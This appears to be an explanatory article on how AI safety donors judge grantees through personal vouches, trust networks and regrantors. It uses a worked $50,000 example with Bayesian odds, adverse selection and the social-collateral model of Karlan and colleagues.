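# Personal trust and vouching in AI safety giving

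## Why do AI safety donors judge grantees by asking people they know?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or systems that escape human control. Donors pay for much of this work, including research, policy work and training for newcomers. Many of them, including private individuals and professional funders, decide whom to fund partly by asking people they trust.

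Suppose a donor has $50,000 to give, and three researchers who have just started a group want the money for their first project. They have no results yet, only a short plan, and the donor can't tell whether the plan is any good. But a friend of hers at an AI laboratory used to work with the group's founder and says the founder is excellent, so she sends the money.

Due diligence means the checks a donor makes on a grantee before giving money. In this case, most of it was one conversation. The friend is the voucher, and what the friend said is a vouch, a statement by someone the donor trusts that a person or project deserves support. Both depend on the donor's trust network, which is the people she knows and believes, plus the people they in turn know and believe. The founder belonged to that network before the donor had heard of the group.

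### Four ways of relying on people

"Asking around" covers several practices that donors easily confuse. The donor might know the founder personally, perhaps from a shared job, and then she relies only on her own judgement. In the case above, she instead asks a friend she trusts, so she depends on what the friend saw and how high his standards are. She can at least ask him how long he and the founder worked together, and on what.

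Following a respected researcher's public endorsement differs from asking an acquaintance, because the endorser writes for everybody and knows nothing about the particular donor. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger thezvi mentions the guides for donors that he published in 2024 and 2025, after several rounds of judging applications for a large fund. Readers of such a guide usually can't question its author, but the endorsement stays public under the author's name, so anyone can later compare it with what the grantee did.

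The loosest practice is to rely on what people in the field generally say about someone, with no one person accountable for that judgement. Organisations also rely on this kind of community reputation. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, started a fund in 2022 and asked the advisory firm Longview Philanthropy to run it, partly because of Longview's "reputation in the effective giving ecosystem" (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*).

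These practices are hard for a donor to tell apart. A friend who calls a founder excellent may have watched her work for two years, or may be repeating what he heard at a conference.

### Why the practice is so common here

AI safety donors ask people they know mainly because nobody can measure the work very well. In global health, by contrast, if a charity hands out a malaria drug, researchers can compare cases in villages that received it with cases in villages that did not. GiveWell uses studies like this to estimate how much good health and poverty programmes do per dollar. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It also runs a fund for donors "who wanted the most certainty", as its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* puts it.

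No AI safety fund could honestly offer that. If the three researchers succeed, the benefit may be a slightly lower chance of disaster, which nobody can count. Townsend found that experts often disagree about whether a given grant in this area does good or harm, which is a more basic disagreement than one about how much good it does. Evidence can also take too long to gather. When Trazzi (2025) asked an online forum *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel, a funder who had earlier worked at GiveWell, replied that one of the studies behind GiveWell's work took, as she understood it, eight years from start to publication. AI safety research topics can come in and out of fashion in less time than that.

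Professional grantmakers, the people whose job is to investigate and recommend grants, therefore work less differently from the $50,000 donor than one might expect. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes the usual method as a mix of personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. Calculation helps with smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. Since applicants may slant what they report, grantmakers also talk to neutral experts and to people who have worked closely with the applicant. (80,000 Hours is a careers organisation, and its main funder is also the largest AI safety funder, so it knows this practice from close up and has little reason to be harsh about it.)

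Attempts to find a more objective measure tend to end up relying on people's opinions again. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a donor wanted one question that would fit most AI safety proposals, and settled on whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor will take a costly, publicly documented step that relies on the project's work. This is a better test than a compliment, because the actor has to stake something. But the donor chose it as a stand-in for impact, reasoning that uptake by influential people shows that the community values the work, so the test still measures opinion.

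Many grantees also have no track record to inspect. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, quotes an example from Alexander Berger, the chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected with Stanford, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. It started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. In 2019 a donor could judge little beyond the idea and the students. Berger picked this example because it went well, and many student projects that looked the same at the start will have failed.

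Donors also ask people they know because it is quick. A phone call to a mutual acquaintance takes an afternoon, which matters when an applicant is choosing between a grant and a salary. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and needed seed money for a new organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

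Another reason is that very few people are available to assess grantees more thoroughly. Hazell guesses that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made the estimate in twenty minutes in March 2026 and has low confidence in it. While at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or sit in a queue, mostly because nobody had time to assess them.

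This shortage affects small donors more than large ones. A member of Longview's staff, replying to Trazzi, offered advice to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. thezvi reports that Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026 to help funders share the work of judging applicants, also welcomes funders who give at least $100,000 a year. Our donor, with $50,000, is below both thresholds. She can give to a pooled fund and let its managers choose, or she can pick a grantee herself. If she picks, her friend at the laboratory may well be the best-informed person willing to talk to her.

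### Is there a GiveWell for AI safety?

At the end of 2026, there still seems to be no organisation that publishes regular, evidence-based comparisons of AI safety charities that a stranger to the field could follow. The people who replied to Trazzi in September 2025 agreed that none existed, but gave different reasons.

Michael Dickens, who writes in detail about his own donations, thought that to estimate how much $10 million for a given group would reduce the risk of extinction, someone would have to invent the most important inputs. Readers would dispute those inputs, and small differences in them would greatly change the answer. He still thinks people should make such estimates more often. Neel Nanda, another respondent, suggested a more modest version, in which the analyst states a set of assumptions and estimates what an extra million dollars would do if they hold.

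Austin Chen, the founder of the funding platform Manifund, agreed that impact is hard to measure but also gave social reasons. He described AI safety as a close-knit field where impressions travel by word of mouth and where it is uncomfortable to publish criticism of people one will keep meeting. Large funders also gain little from publishing their analyses, since they will get their money anyway and would risk trouble by doing so.

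Asking a knowledgeable friend is a reasonable second best if Dickens has found the main obstacle, because the better option doesn't exist. But if Chen has, some of the useful knowledge does exist, and the habit of sharing it privately helps keep it unpublished. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Chen's is more uncomfortable because it means that relying on acquaintances helps cause the shortage of published information that seems to justify it.

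Attempts to fill the gap have been small. *GiveWell for AI safety* is based on about 20 hours of work, and its writer expected to reach quite different conclusions after 100. Chen and a colleague published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety, but in April 2026 he said that Manifund had nothing further in preparation. The adviser Founders Pledge has explained its five AI grants from the first half of 2026, which is useful but is a funder's case for its own choices.

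The most ambitious plan is grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects that need money. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, complains that most opportunities are accessible only through insider networks and that experienced grantmakers share their real opinions only in private. He wants experienced reviewers to publish their favourite projects with reasons, so that a new funder can find projects that "multiple people I trust think are excellent". If the plan works, vouches will be public and signed, but measurement will not replace them.

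Giving What We Can comes nearest to an outside check, but it reviews funds rather than individual charities. In 2023 it reviewed two funds that give to AI safety among other causes, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. It recommended both and found no clear reason to prefer either. The Long-Term Future Fund now has a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which launched in August 2026 with a new team. Giving What We Can's staff explain in *Transformative AI Fund* that they do not think the 2023 recommendation carries over to the new fund, which they will most likely review in early 2027.

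Townsend is candid about the review's limits. His team had about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning. It saw only some of the grant files, and it had itself started the Longview fund it was reviewing. On one technical grant, the team could follow the reasoning and found no flaw in it, but had to take most of the key premises from Longview and its advisers. The case for that grant included very positive references for the people it would pay. So a donor who relies on this review trusts Giving What We Can, which trusts Longview, which trusts its advisers and the referees. Her $50,000 still depends partly on someone vouching for the grantees, and she doesn't know who that is. She does benefit from more scrutiny, because several people at Longview had looked at the case, and nearly every file the reviewers saw included written arguments against the grant.

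### The present funders, and the ones about to arrive

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety donor. Financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, it gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. By rough public counts, Longview directed about $60 million in 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, about $35 million. That fund and Lightcone Commons, which expected to give about $20 million in its first round, both use the S-process, in which several evaluators state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant and software allocates the money. Manifund, at around $6 million, gives some of its money through regrantors, individuals who receive a budget to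 grant at their own discretion. The Transformative AI Fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects.

Staff of AI companies may soon change this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half its staff take part in a programme for donating their shares, and that the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. It cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion more from the company at $95 a share. The price had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. The seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges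 are not binding.

The pledges cover charity of every kind, so nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety, but a small part would be enough to matter. About a fifth of the employees' pledged stock would match all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026, which 80,000 Hours estimates at under $5 billion.

The money will not arrive at once. Many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press report in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders may have to wait until November. OpenAI's staff have had earlier chances to sell. In a deal that came to light in August 2026, the company bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to unnamed sources in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of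 potential IPO*. Earlier sales totaled $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. OpenAI has not yet listed on the stock market, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thinks it will be ready to in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

These donors are personally closer to the people asking for money than earlier donors were. Hazell quotes Berger as saying that MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Other alumni presumably work at the small groups that will be looking for grants. A safety researcher at Anthropic with shares to give away probably has former colleagues and housemates among the applicants, unlike a retired banker.

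The new donors will also have reason to avoid strangers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that anyone who can find a soon-to-be billionaire's email address or phone number "will just be knocking down their door". thezvi expects most of the new donors to be very busy, to have expertise in other fields, and to worry, if they are wise, that starting to give will spoil their ordinary friendships. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, the founder of Lightcone Commons, who says many such funders hand their giving to relatives or old friends. Both men have a stake in this claim, since Habryka offers an alternative to that arrangement and thezvi evaluates applications for it. Still, the prediction is plausible, because donors with little time and many people asking them for money will tend to rely on those they knew before they were rich.

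The three researchers' friend at the laboratory vouched for them, and somebody else paid. From spring 2027, the friend may have the money and could then make a grant without involving anyone else.

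## What can a vouch tell a donor that an application cannot?

An application contains the applicants' plans and what they choose to say about themselves. A vouch can add what somebody else saw of them. How much it adds depends on how often the voucher also praises people who turn out to be no good, and donors rarely ask about that.

### How far one vouch should move a donor

Go back to the donor with $50,000 and the three researchers. Suppose 20% of the new groups that ask her for money are good, in the sense that she would still want to fund them if she knew everything about them. Suppose also that her friend at the laboratory would endorse 60% of the good groups and 15% of the rest. (These rates are invented. How accurate real endorsements are is an empirical question, and a harder one.)

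Suppose 20 out of 100 groups are good, and a donor's friend endorses 12 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80. Half of the groups he endorses are good, so his vouch raises the chance that a group is good from 20% to 50%. That is a large improvement for one phone call, but if the donor funds every group he endorses, she will still be wrong half the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. It is simplest with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or one good group for every four others. The rule is then:

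*odds after the vouch = odds before × (chance of this vouch if the group is good ÷ chance of it if the group is not)*

For the friend, the ratio in the brackets is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, so odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4, a probability of 50%.

Suppose the founder's former supervisor also endorses the group. She is as discerning as the friend and has never discussed the founder with him. The odds multiply by 4 again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. Her vouch adds this much only because she reached her view separately. If she praises the founder because the friend told her to expect great things, she would have done so whether the group was good or bad, so her ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. Most pairs of vouchers probably fall in between. If the supervisor repeats the friend half of the time and judges for herself the other half, her vouch raises the chance to about 58%. In a field where impressions travel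 by word of mouth, five endorsements may give a donor little more evidence than one.

A more generous man than the friend might endorse the same 60% of good groups but also 50% of the rest. He would endorse 12 good groups and 40 others, so his vouch would raise the chance that a group is good only from 20% to 23%. The two men may use exactly the same words on the phone, and each would have backed 12 of the 20 good groups. The donor therefore learns little from hearing that a voucher spotted some now-famous organisation early. She would need to know how many duds he was equally keen on, and people tend to forget those.

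A donor also learns something when the strict friend won't endorse a group. He withholds his endorsement from 40% of good groups and 85% of the rest, so if he knows a founder's work and doesn't endorse it, the chance that the group is good falls from 20% to about 11%. If the generous man knows the work and doesn't endorse it, the chance falls only to 17%.

All this assumes that the donor chose whom to ask. Often the applicant chooses, which weakens the vouch. Suppose the founder has five former colleagues, each as strict as the friend and each judging independently, and she refers the donor to one who will endorse her. About 99% of good groups could find an endorser among five colleagues, but so could 56% of the others. The endorsement then raises the chance that the group is good to 31%, compared with 50% if the donor had picked the colleague.

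### What makes a voucher worth hearing

A vouch is more informative when the gap between the voucher's two rates is wider, and the most obvious thing that widens it is having watched the person work. Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, reports that when grantmakers seriously consider a project and still reject it, they mostly do so because they doubt the applicant's competence or fit for that project. Linch, the forum name of Linchuan Zhang, assessed applications part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund, and he acknowledges that the fund's own vetting is sometimes at fault. A research plan reveals little about competence or fit, but a colleague who shared an office with the founder for two years knows whether she finishes things and how she reacts when an experiment fails.

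But people with this sort of knowledge usually have some tie to the founder. Linch found that people who know enough to make an informed decision often have a conflict of interest, so a donor who refuses to listen to the founder's friends and colleagues will mostly hear from people who know less.

A voucher needs to have watched the person and be able to judge the work. The friend may know that the founder is diligent and honest without knowing whether her research idea is new or would make AI systems safer. If he also endorses the idea, the donor should treat that as a second and much weaker vouch, because people who are impressive in one subject often don't mention when they are talking about another.

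The voucher also has to be willing to say no, since his vouch is much stronger evidence when he endorses 15% of the weaker groups than when he endorses 50%. A donor who has heard a friend decline to vouch for several people the friend likes has some evidence that the friend is selective. A vouch is also more useful if the voucher stands to lose something when it proves wrong. Manifund tries to arrange this by publishing each grant with the regrantor's name and written reasons, so that regrantors build up a track record, according to *Announcing Manifund Regrants*. A private vouch leaves no such record, so the voucher mainly risks the donor's good opinion of him.

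### What is lost along a chain of acquaintances

In *Trust and Social Collateral*, Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) work out how much a person's good opinion can secure, though for loans rather than gifts. They treat friendships as security, as a house is for a mortgage. In one of their examples, an Amsterdam shipyard would not release a Norwegian shipowner's repaired ship without £200,000 in cash. He telephoned a banker in London, who asked an Amsterdam bank to pay the yard at once. The Amsterdam bank had no direct connection with the shipowner, but if he had failed to pay, it could have sought the money from the London banker, who could have sought it from the shipowner.

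In the model, every tie has a value to the two people it joins. If the tie between a borrower and a lender is worth 2, the lender can safely lend the borrower a car worth up to 2, because a borrower who kept it would lose a friendship worth at least as much. A common friend whose tie to the borrower is worth 3 and whose tie to the lender is worth 4 can vouch for another 3, which raises the limit to 5. She can't vouch for 4, because the borrower would rather lose her friendship than hand over 4. If her two ties swapped values, she could still vouch for only 3, because she would rather lose the lender's friendship than pass on more than that.

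A chain of acquaintances can secure a loan only up to the value of its weakest tie, but the amounts secured by separate chains add together. Suppose a borrower doesn't know the lender but they share two acquaintances. If the ties are worth 3 and 4 along one path and 2 and 1 along the other, he can borrow 3 + 1 = 4. The general theorem is that the most one person can borrow from another equals the largest amount that could flow between them if each tie were a pipe with a capacity equal to its value.

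A glowing reference gives a donor little security if it comes from somebody the donor has never met and will never deal with again, however close that person is to the applicant. Suppose a man who wants to borrow a car tells the lender that his cousin will be furious with him if he doesn't return it. This may be true, but the lender has no connection to the cousin, and the two of them could sell the car and split the money.

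Karlan and colleagues extend the model to job references, which are closer to a donor's problem. A weak candidate might bribe his recommenders, and even being nice to them counts as a bribe in the model. The employer can rely on the reference only if her ties to the recommenders are worth more than the most the candidate would pay for the job. A recommender's closeness to the candidate doesn't make the reference more credible, although it may well be how he came to know the candidate's quality. The model also implies that higher stakes need stronger ties. By this reasoning, a donor can rely on a loose acquaintance to learn that a group exists, but much less to decide whether to give it $50,000.

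The authors tested the lending version on a 2005 survey of 299 households in two shantytowns in Lima, which covered 254 informal loans averaging about $23. They measured the strength of a tie by how much time two people spent together. One more strong path between two people multiplied the probability that one borrowed from the other by 2.7, and one more medium path multiplied it by 1.44. Weak paths made no clear difference. As the theory predicts, a path that joined a weak tie to a stronger one increased borrowing no more than would be expected from the weak tie alone. The authors acknowledge that people may spend more time together because one has lent the other money, and that the data can't completely rule out that lenders were just being kind or knew more about their close friends.

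A larger problem with applying the model to AI safety giving is that it assumes everyone sees whether the borrower returned the car. If a small research group achieves little, it may take years for anyone to be sure of that, and the founder can usually point to bad luck. A friend who vouched for her will then rarely be held responsible, so his relationship with the donor is weaker security for a grant than it would be for a loan of the same size.

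The model is also about honesty, but a chain loses information even when everyone in it is honest. Suppose the person who worked with the founder is as strict as the friend in the first example, and the donor hears his opinion through an acquaintance who reports it faithfully 80% of the time and otherwise just says something pleasant. A good report now raises the chance from 20% to 35%, instead of to 50%. If the report passes through a second such acquaintance, the chance rises only to 29%. Doubts get lost because the pleasant remark is the same whatever the first person thought.

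### What one fund knew about the people it turned down

A vouch is good news that someone is happy to pass on, but some of the most useful private information is bad news. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) describes some applications he saw rejected, mostly by the Long-Term Future Fund. Many later got money from other grantmakers or private donors. He changed details and merged some cases to protect the applicants, so outsiders can't check them. He also chose the cases partly because they involved possible harm. He says most rejections happen simply because the fund doesn't expect the results to justify the cost.

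Several cases depended on claims only a specialist could test. One academic proposed what he presented as a new line of safety research, in a field none of the fund's grantmakers knew. Linch asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him it was a common line of inquiry there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the standpoint of an under-represented discipline. An acquaintance in that general field, whom colleagues could vouch for, said the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the field's usual standards. A third application was full of buzzwords and came with a few endorsements from community members. After reading it closely and discussing it, the grantmakers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research into making AI more capable, and the endorsements did not help.

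Other cases depended on what the fund knew about an applicant's past work. One applicant seemed smart and had a promising plan, but had produced no results from an earlier research grant, not even negative ones, and had given no explanation. Others had produced something, but it was mediocre enough that the fund preferred to spend its money elsewhere. Linch thinks this may be the most common reason on his list. To a donor meeting such an applicant for the first time, the previous grant from a known fund looks like a recommendation.

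There were also doubts about the person. In one case another grantmaker, who had already said no, described serious problems with the project leader's professional competence in a field where mistakes are dangerous. In another, a colleague at the fund had heard rumours. Linch made his own inquiries and found enough to refuse the grant. As examples of such concerns, he lists credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts or harm to others at work.

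While looking into a few minor warning signs in an applicant's history, Linch learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and is reasonably sure that none of what he feared happened. He concludes that too much caution can do net harm. He could find this out only because someone else had funded the project. When a fund's doubts stop a project, nobody learns whether they were justified, so funds will tend to miss some of the cases where they were too cautious.

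In the last example, which involves no secret about an applicant, donors acted as if the fund had vouched for projects when nobody had. Several donors told one of the fund's managers that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would have done so, and they could do it faster. When the manager looked into these grants, he found that the fund had already rejected some of the projects, and he doubted that some of the others would have passed.

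Linch gives several reasons why the fund keeps such things to itself. People shared some of the information in confidence. Writing up each refusal takes time and makes enemies, and it can look like a powerful body attacking an individual. If the fund publicly condemned applicants, promising people might stop applying, and other funders might copy what he calls its highly subjective choices. The other funders also often never ask.

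### Should funders share such judgements privately?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs his own grants programme, asked under the post why grantmakers don't have a private channel where they can say they are considering John Smith and ask for thoughts. Linch replied that some of them were working on it. Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund added that his fund and one team at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had been doing something similar for about a year, but that data protection made it hard for most applications. Austin Chen of Manifund objected that every query interrupts somebody and that the applicant has to wait for the slowest reply. He thought checks were worth doing for grants above about $50,000, and said Manifund had done them for 2 of its first 20 or so grants.

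A commenter called Yellow had a more basic objection. If a judgement is too private, too subjective or too unkind to publish, those are also reasons not to share it among the few people who control the money. Going through the list, Yellow argued that the specialists' verdicts were opinions and that the next funder should form its own. Someone who failed to deliver once on a small grant deserved a second chance elsewhere, as in any other profession, though repeated failure might justify a quiet warning. Plagiarism and faked data called for a public statement, so funders would have very little left to share privately.

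Linch agreed with some of this, but he thinks one funder should tell another what the other can't see or judge for itself. His made-up example is an applicant whose "novel" approach to asteroid risks any astronomer in the area would recognise as standard. He would also share what he had learned about someone's character if his sources agreed to it, and otherwise only his conclusion. In his view, a funder should not tell another that a proposal fell below its bar, or that earlier work was poor if the work is public and the other funder is competent to read it. Nor should it repeat confidences, such as that a project stopped because of a family tragedy.

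Most of this line seems right. A fact that the second funder didn't have is new evidence, but a verdict on a document both can read is mostly the first funder's opinion counted twice. If three more funders adopt that verdict, the applicant will seem to have failed four independent tests. The line is weakest when a funder shares a conclusion without the grounds for it, because the second funder can't tell how much weight to give it and the applicant can't answer something he has never heard. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of a platform for public evaluations of safety projects, gave the example of a false rumour that someone is a drug addict, which a long-standing flatmate could correct if they heard it.

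Another commenter, weeatquince, said grantmakers should perhaps share with each other only what they would also tell the applicant. That would be a good rule if grantmakers told applicants much, but mostly they didn't. Linch once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for someone but let himself be talked out of sending it. He said the fund would need about three times the staff to give even modest feedback to most rejected applicants. Chen suggested a channel in which only grantmakers could write but anyone could read. He reckoned that 97% of the time he would be happy for the applicant and everybody else to see what he thought, though the other 3% presumably includes most of the cases that worried Linch.

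None of these arrangements would have helped the donor with $50,000 much. Linch said funders could not systematically coordinate with individual rich donors, so the donor would have to ask for herself.

### Why an unfunded project may be worse than it looks

She has a reason to ask even if nobody has hinted at a problem. Projects still seeking money tend to be worse than they look, because better-informed funders have already declined them. This is called adverse selection, and the winner's curse is the same problem from the donor's side. In an auction where ten companies bid on an oil field, the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated its value most, even if the ten estimates are right on average. Similarly, when several funders consider a project and only one pays, that one probably had the most optimistic view of it.

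After the friend's vouch, she put the chance that the project is good at 50%. Suppose three informed funders have also looked at it, and each independently funds a good project 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. All three would decline a good project 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and a bad one 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If all three have declined, the probability that the project is good falls to 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 34.3), or about 7%. Even though each funder misses three good projects in ten, their combined refusals outweigh the friend's vouch many times over.

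Usually, though, she knows only that the project has no money. If there is a 50% chance that all three looked at it and a 50% chance that none did, the lack of money counts much less against the project, and her estimate is 43%.

| What the donor knows | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| No informed funder has looked | 50% |
| One looked and declined | 30% |
| Two looked and declined | 16% |
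| Three looked and declined | 7% |
| No money so far; even chance that all three looked, otherwise none did | 43% |
| No money so far; each funder separately had an even chance of having looked | 31% |

The 7% figure depends heavily on the three funders deciding independently. If they all declined because of one conversation with the same former colleague, their refusals count as one, and the figure is nearer 30%. Linch raises this point against his own side, noting that well-coordinated grantmakers may make the same mistakes. The funders' reasons also matter. Niki Kotsenko, a commenter on his post, pointed out that if funders say no only because they have run out of money, the next donor learns nothing about the project from a refusal.

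On the same numbers, having many funders is both good and bad. One of these funders alone would pay for 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. With three, 97% of good projects will find at least one willing to pay, but so will 66% of bad ones. That may be acceptable if a bad project merely wastes money, but if it could do damage, letting the most optimistic funder decide for everybody is a problem, which people in this field call the unilateralist's curse.

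### Does it matter if some of the grants are bad?

In his comments on the 2023 post, Chen compared admitting a class at Harvard with investing in very young companies. A university wants a high average, while an early investor mainly wants not to miss the one Facebook and will pay for 99 failures to get it. He thought that funding for the long-term future was more like early investing, although its results are much harder to measure than a company's. He said his own start-up, Manifold, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to Alexander's programme, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had turned it down.

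Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money, but a grantee can do harm, for example by being combative and unconvincing in public or by relying on their own judgement and mishandling dangerous information.

Chen accepted that this matters but said that how much depends on how bad the worst projects are. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding everything yields 600 units, before counting the cost of the grants. Someone who selects ten projects and avoids every harmful one does better only if the ten include the great one more than 60% of the time. Chen believes that the best projects often don't look that good at the start. Now suppose that two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm. Funding everything then does 1,000 units of net harm, and a check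 that stopped the three harmful projects would be well worth having even if it also stopped one of the two great ones.

Chen's intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. Neither man offered data, and it is hard to see where they could get any. Chen is probably right about research such as studying how a model works inside, because failure there usually means a paper nobody reads. His case is weaker for political work and for new organisations that will speak for the field, and weaker still where experts can't agree whether a grant does good or harm.

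He had not changed his mind by June 2025, when Nottingham's *Announcing Manival* (2025) presented a software tool for assessing grants that she had built with him and a colleague. Asked about adverse selection, he guessed, without much confidence, that the losses from it were negligible next to the possible gains from growing the field. A commenter called tlevin agreed that other problems were bigger but said donors should worry more when the gift is large, the person or organisation has been around for a while, or the project is risky. Large funders have often never heard of a small new project, but they have probably met a five-year-old organisation seeking a six-figure sum, and may have turned it down. In such cases tlevin told donors to check with professional grantmakers, and mentioned that Open Philanthropy now had an advisory service they could write to.

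Judged by that list, the three researchers are about as safe as a case gets, because they have only just started and $50,000 is not a large grant. If they turned out to have been looking for money for eighteen months, the donor should reconsider.

### Asking the people who may have said no

The most direct advice comes from *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026), a March post for new grantmakers by someone who researches what to fund and advises donors. ("LARPing" means play-acting.) Stein-Perlman calls adverse selection extremely important. He argues that if others could have funded a project, a donor's money makes a difference only when none of them wanted to, and they may have known of a problem with it. He recommends asking the grantmakers and experts who might know about the problem.

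The example with three funders shows how much this can help. If the donor knows only that the project has no money, her estimate is 43%. If she asks the funders, there is an 84% chance she will hear that none of them has looked at it, which returns her estimate to 50%. Otherwise she will hear that all three said no, and her estimate will fall to 7%. So the call will usually reassure her, and about one time in six it will save her from a probable mistake. If Hazell's estimate is roughly right, there are also few people to call, though they are busy because there are so few of them.

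A donor who calls a grantmaker about a founder may get an answer that is hard to use. Stein-Perlman warns that grantmakers can't always explain their view, because parts of it are secret or explaining it would take too long. The donor may learn only that a fund turned the founder down, and then have to guess whether it knew something about the founder or just had better uses for the money. He also cautions that many of his points come from reasoning in advance rather than from experience. This seems to be one of them, since he doesn't report how often such a call changed a decision.

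Stein-Perlman doesn't think a donor should always investigate a project seriously before funding it. When nobody has time to do that, a donor who funds only what she has seriously checked will miss some excellent projects. In a reply to a comment, he said he simply funds a small project if it is in an area he covers, seems great, and he can hardly imagine regretting the grant much more than if he had burned the money. He adds that a donor who is easy to exploit loses money and also encourages people to try to exploit her. He also suspects that more of the small projects in his area could do serious harm than in the commenter's area.

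## How is trust in particular people turned into grants?

After her phone calls, the donor with $50,000 still has to decide whose judgement to act on. She can follow her friend's judgement and pay the three researchers herself, or give the money to a programme in which somebody else picks the trusted people. In such a programme, it matters how many of them have to support a project before it gets funded.

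### Following a friend or a published list

A donor needs no procedure to follow a friend and very little to follow a published list. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as thezvi, sorts the organisations he likes by cause, marks his confidence in each as high, medium or low, and estimates how much more money it could use (Mowshowitz, 2025). Most of his knowledge comes from two rounds as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He judges an organisation separately from its need for money. For instance, he has high confidence in the AI Futures Project but marks it as needing nothing for now.

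Everything on the list is praise, even the low ratings, which often mean only that he ran out of time to investigate. He leaves out organisations that he thinks would make poor use of the next dollar, but also those that asked to be left out and those he has never heard of. The donor therefore can't infer much from an absence, whereas she could when the strict friend knew a founder's work and wouldn't endorse it. The three researchers aren't on the list because they have only just started.

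Mowshowitz lists his own policy organisation first and himself second. His top pick after those is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and he sits on the board of its former parent organisation. He discloses this, so readers know to discount the entry, but not by how much.

He doesn't want donors to follow the list too closely. He thinks they do best to give where they have local knowledge, meaning to people whose work they know about from their own information. His main reason is adverse selection, which matters less if a project lacks money only because no funder has heard of it. It is hard to know whether that is why, since most founders would rather believe that funders haven't considered their project yet than that funders rejected it.

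In our donor's case, her friend has the local knowledge. Mowshowitz would probably not mind, because he tells donors, and staff of AI laboratories in particular, to compare notes with individuals they trust. He worries more about people who hand their decisions to large institutions. He warns against spending more time checking a small donation than the money is worth. He tells readers making a large donation to assume that he gave no organisation as much attention as it deserved, unless he already knew it from elsewhere.

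### Giving one person a budget

A donor without a well-placed friend can fund a regrantor's budget instead. The FTX Future Fund pioneered this model, according to *Announcing Manifund Regrants*.

Manifund starts by choosing the regrantors, which Manifund (2025) calls the most important choice it and its donors face. It wants people who have backed good projects early, can spend about five hours a month on the work, and will hear of projects that other funders miss. It mostly avoids people who can already steer grant money. Anyone can apply. Donors can leave the choice to Manifund, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate one of their own. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its costs.

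For 2025, each Manifund regrantor was to have at least $100,000. The first ten included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Manifund made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview, partly because Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. Several of the ten had previously received Manifund grants. Manifund sees this as a way to give more influence to people who have done well, but it also means that past grantees help choose new ones.

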